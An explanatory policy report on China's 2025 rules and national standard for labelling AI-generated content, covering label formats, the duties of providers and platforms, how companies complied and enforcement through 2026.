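Regulators review a service through model filing before it launches, while the labelling rules apply to each text, picture, recording or video it then produces. The rules bind both the companies that generate this material and the people who post it. The CAC and three other agencies, responsible for industry, policing and broadcasting, published the measures on 14 March 2025. A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, gives the technical details. Both took effect on 1 September 2025.

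The duty to label AI-generated content predates the 2025 standard. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), a study by the Oxford China Policy Lab, traces it to 2019 rules that required "prominent" labels on synthetic audio and video without defining "prominent". The 2022 deep-synthesis rules extended the duty to text and images, and the Interim Measures repeated it. The 2025 standard specified a size, position and file format for the labels.

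### What a label contains

Users can see or hear an explicit label. Providers must add one when their content could confuse or mislead the public, a condition that OCPL finds poorly defined. The standard's list of typical cases includes chatbots, cloned voices, face-swapping and text-to-video tools, so most consumer products probably meet this condition. An implicit label sits in the file's metadata, the descriptive data stored with the content. Providers must add it whether or not the content could confuse anyone.

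The Standardization Administration of China's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), the text of GB 45438-2025, sets these requirements for explicit labels:

| Medium | Form | Position | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Words, or a small "AI" mark like a trademark sign | Start, end or a suitable point in the middle | Clearly legible |
| Image | Words | Edge or corner | Characters at least 5% as tall as the shortest side |
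| Audio | A spoken notice, or "AI" in Morse code | Start, end or a suitable point in the middle | Normal speaking speed, or a clearly audible rhythm |
| Video | Words | Edge or corner of the opening frames, with optional repeats later | Characters at least 5% as tall as the shortest side, shown for at least two seconds |

The label must identify the content as generated or synthesised by AI. "AI生成" ("AI-generated") is enough, but "AI" alone is acceptable only as the small mark on text. On a vertical phone video 1,080 pixels wide, the characters must be at least 54 pixels tall. A chatbot can instead keep a notice on screen near its answers or at the edge of the window.

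The implicit label has the same contents in every medium. The provider records a status code, its own name or code and a unique number for the item under a field name that includes "AIGC" (AI-generated content). Two further entries record the platform that distributes the item and the number that platform gives it. The status code is 1 if the content is AI-generated, 2 if it may be and 3 if a platform suspects it is. Spare fields can hold a digital signature, which helps to reveal tampering.

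The standard makes digital watermarks optional, although these signals, hidden in the pixels or sound, would be harder to remove than metadata. Yu Yonghe, who heads the CAC's technical bureau, explains in an article translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* that many smaller websites lack the skills for watermarking. The CAC also wanted to limit storage and processing costs, so a file keeps the details of only the last platform that distributed it. Investigators can still identify the generator from an intact label, but they can't trace every platform that distributed the file.

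### Who has to do what

AI providers have the most duties. They must add both kinds of label and make sure that a file keeps the visible one when a user downloads it. AGORA's English translation, *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), includes an exception in Article 9. A provider may supply a copy without a visible label if the user asks for one, as long as the user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling and the provider keeps the relevant logs for at least six months. The metadata must stay in place. Providers must also submit labelling materials with their algorithm filing and security assessment, so labelling is now part of the process of launching a product.

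App stores must ask developers whether an app offers generative AI and, if it does, check its labelling materials. Users who post AI-generated content must declare it with the platform's labelling tool. The measures forbid anyone from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding a label, or supplying tools for doing so.

A content platform, such as a video app or social network, first checks the file's metadata for an implicit label. If the label confirms that the content is AI-generated, the platform tells viewers so. If there is no such label but the user declares the content AI-generated, the platform tells viewers that it may be. If there is neither an implicit label nor a declaration, but the platform finds a visible label or other traces of AI, it marks the content as suspected of being AI-generated. The platform then writes its finding and its own details into the metadata.

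Sources differ on whether platforms have to search for those traces. OCPL says they must actively detect AI content, but Yu writes that the system does not make detection mandatory. The text of Article 6 supports Yu, because the duty to mark suspected content applies only after a platform has found such traces. In practice, platforms have less choice, since regulators have repeatedly ordered them to find and remove unlabelled material.

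### One video from generator to Douyin

Suppose someone uses Jimeng AI, a ByteDance image and video generator also called Dreamina, to make a clip of a flooded city street. Jimeng displays "AI-generated" in a corner of the opening frames for at least two seconds. It also writes status code 1, its own name and the clip's number into the metadata. The user downloads the file, uploads it to Douyin, ByteDance's short-video app, and declares that it is AI-made. Douyin reads the metadata, adds its own name as the distributor, and displays a notice beside the video, which viewers can see even if they miss the label in the opening frames.

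Users can upload a clip without its visible label. OCPL reports that Jimeng gives paying subscribers copies without a watermark, which Article 9 allows on the conditions above. A free user could crop the picture or trim the opening seconds. Douyin can still identify the clip as AI-generated as long as the metadata is intact.

The metadata is easier to lose than the words on the picture, and it can be lost by accident. According to OCPL, converting a file to another format, re-exporting it from editing software or transferring it between platforms can strip the metadata out. If the user shortens the flood clip in an editor that discards metadata, Douyin has to rely on the user's declaration and can say only that the video may be AI-generated. If the user also declares nothing, Douyin has to spot the clip with its own software or reviewers, or people will see what looks like footage of a real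 flood.

Detection software is particularly likely to miss AI edits to real material. OCPL cites commercial detectors that scored 91% on images made entirely by AI but 55% on real photographs with one part edited by AI. These results are for still images and may not apply to video, but they suggest that false floodwater added to real footage of a street would be harder to detect than a fully generated scene.

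### How companies complied

Text loses any file metadata when someone copies it out of a chat window. Caixin's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) reports that Zhipu's Qingyan chatbot addresses this by attaching a disclaimer to copied text, and that it also displays an "AI-generated" notice. Users can remove the disclaimer only by deliberately deleting it. Caixin also names DeepSeek among the companies that had put compliance measures in place. These details come from a digest that Caixin marks as AI-generated.

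The video site Bilibili introduced its labelling tool in late August 2025, and Douyin followed in September. Douyin said it would add labels when creators failed to, Zhang reported for Jiemian News in *China enforces AI labeling rules as deepfakes proliferate*. Qiao (2025) reports in *China’s New AI Content Labeling Rules Take Effect* that Bilibili told users about the change through site messages, pop-ups and explanatory videos. In Shanghai, the local cyberspace office brought together more than 30 AI companies to recognise and verify one another's embedded labels, which are of little use to a platform that can't read them.

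Xiaohongshu, a lifestyle app also known as RedNote, began with a three-step guide to labelling and a warning that it might add labels itself. It became stricter in February 2026, after realistic videos made with ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 model drew complaints about impersonation. Dou (2026) reports in *Xiaohongshu to Limit Reach of Unlabeled AI Posts After Seedance 2.0 Backlash* that the app would restrict the distribution of unlabelled AI posts. From January to April it also acted on more than 800,000 accounts run by AI and nearly 150,000 AI-generated fake posts. OCPL attributes this effort partly to commercial interest, since Xiaohongshu markets itself as a place to meet real people.

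Yu gives the largest figures for compliance. In the first four months, Doubao, DeepSeek and other major generators labelled more than 150 billion items and gave users over a billion labelled files. Douyin, Bilibili, Xiaohongshu, Weibo and other platforms added notices to more than 220 million items. These preliminary statistics from the regulator are good evidence that the large companies built the system, but they don't include an estimate of how many labels were missing, so the share of AI videos that reached viewers unmarked can't be calculated from them.

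These totals leave out the harm to creators. Zhang reported in September 2025 that platforms were mistaking original paintings, articles and videos for AI work, then removing them or showing them to fewer people. ChinaTalk's *Prove You're Human* describes one case in which Xiaohongshu flagged an illustrator's commissioned work as possibly AI-made, and neither its software nor its reviewers could determine whether it was. The illustrator made a bet with another artist, and the two drew live on camera to prove what they could do by hand.

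Zhang Jiyu, a law professor at Renmin University quoted in Huanqiu's *明起AI生成内容必须“亮明身份”*, suggested that platforms could be strict when metadata confirms that content is AI-made, but should avoid serious penalties and offer an easy appeal when they only suspect it. This seems right, because metadata records where a file came from, while detection is only an estimate. The measures require different notices for the two cases but don't set a maximum error rate or create a right of appeal.

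### Enforcement through 2026

The CAC penalised apps first, announcing warnings, correction orders and removals from app stores on 25 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals*. In February 2026 it turned to people who posted unlabelled material, with action against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items. Li (2026), in *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin*, calls the February action the first major enforcement action disclosed under the labelling rules. Some of the cases involved invented incidents and impersonation as well as a missing label, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026).

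Yu had written earlier that month that the mainstream platforms largely complied. On 28 April the CAC nevertheless penalised three ByteDance products: the video editor Jianying, the app Maoxiang and Jimeng AI. Reuters reported that they had failed to implement the required labels effectively, and that the CAC gave no details of the penalties. The case is important because platforms have more difficulty identifying an AI-generated video if the generator didn't label it, and because ByteDance, one of China's largest AI companies, had the engineers to comply.

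A few days later, the OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026) reported more than 98,000 removed accounts. The entry is a machine-written summary in a database of AI incidents, so its figure deserves more caution than the CAC's own counts.

In May the CAC also told short-video platforms to make labelling a compulsory step in uploading, according to Xinhua's *China mandates content labeling for short videos* (2026). Uploaders must now choose from a list of labels that covers fiction as well as AI, though they can still deliberately choose the wrong one. Six platforms, including Douyin, Xiaohongshu and Bilibili, had already updated the labels on about 600,000 old videos, China Daily (2026) reported in March. They had also removed more than 37,000 staged or misleading videos and penalised over 3,400 accounts.

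Since 1 September 2026, makers of AI-generated micro-dramas, which are series of very short episodes, have had to put a notice in every episode. On 2 September the CAC published results from a wider campaign against AI misuse, which had removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against over 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) lists the targets as false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors, so these figures are not totals for missing labels.

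Even the larger numbers are small compared with how much people post. OCPL compares an earlier campaign, which cleared 960,000 items in two months, with the more than 130 million videos uploaded each day across the Chinese internet. In early June 2026, its researcher still found many unlabeled videos on WeChat and Xiaohongshu that were plainly made with AI. The campaigns can deter people who fear losing an account, but they don't come close to checking everything.

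### What the rules require of 36Kr

As a publisher, 36Kr has to follow the labelling rules in its own work. When it posts AI-generated material on WeChat, Weibo or Douyin, it has to declare the material as AI-generated, like any other user. It probably has a platform's duties too, because its own site distributes work by outside contributors.

Those duties are hard to carry out for articles. Text pasted into a publishing system arrives without metadata confirming its origin, so an editor has to ask the contributor or guess from the writing. A columnist whose own work is mislabeled as AI-generated could lose readers, and AI text that the editor misses could put invented facts under a columnist's name. A missing label on a 36Kr article is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote it.

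It is less clear whether machine translations need a visible label, which matters for 36Kr's English edition. The measures define AI-generated content broadly enough to include a language model's translation. But the duty to add a visible label depends on whether the public could be misled, and the standard's example for text is a service that imitates a human writer. A publisher could argue that translating a journalist's article misleads nobody about who wrote it. Readers would still benefit from a notice, because a model can mistranslate a legal term such as 备案, and without a notice they would blame the journalist for the error.
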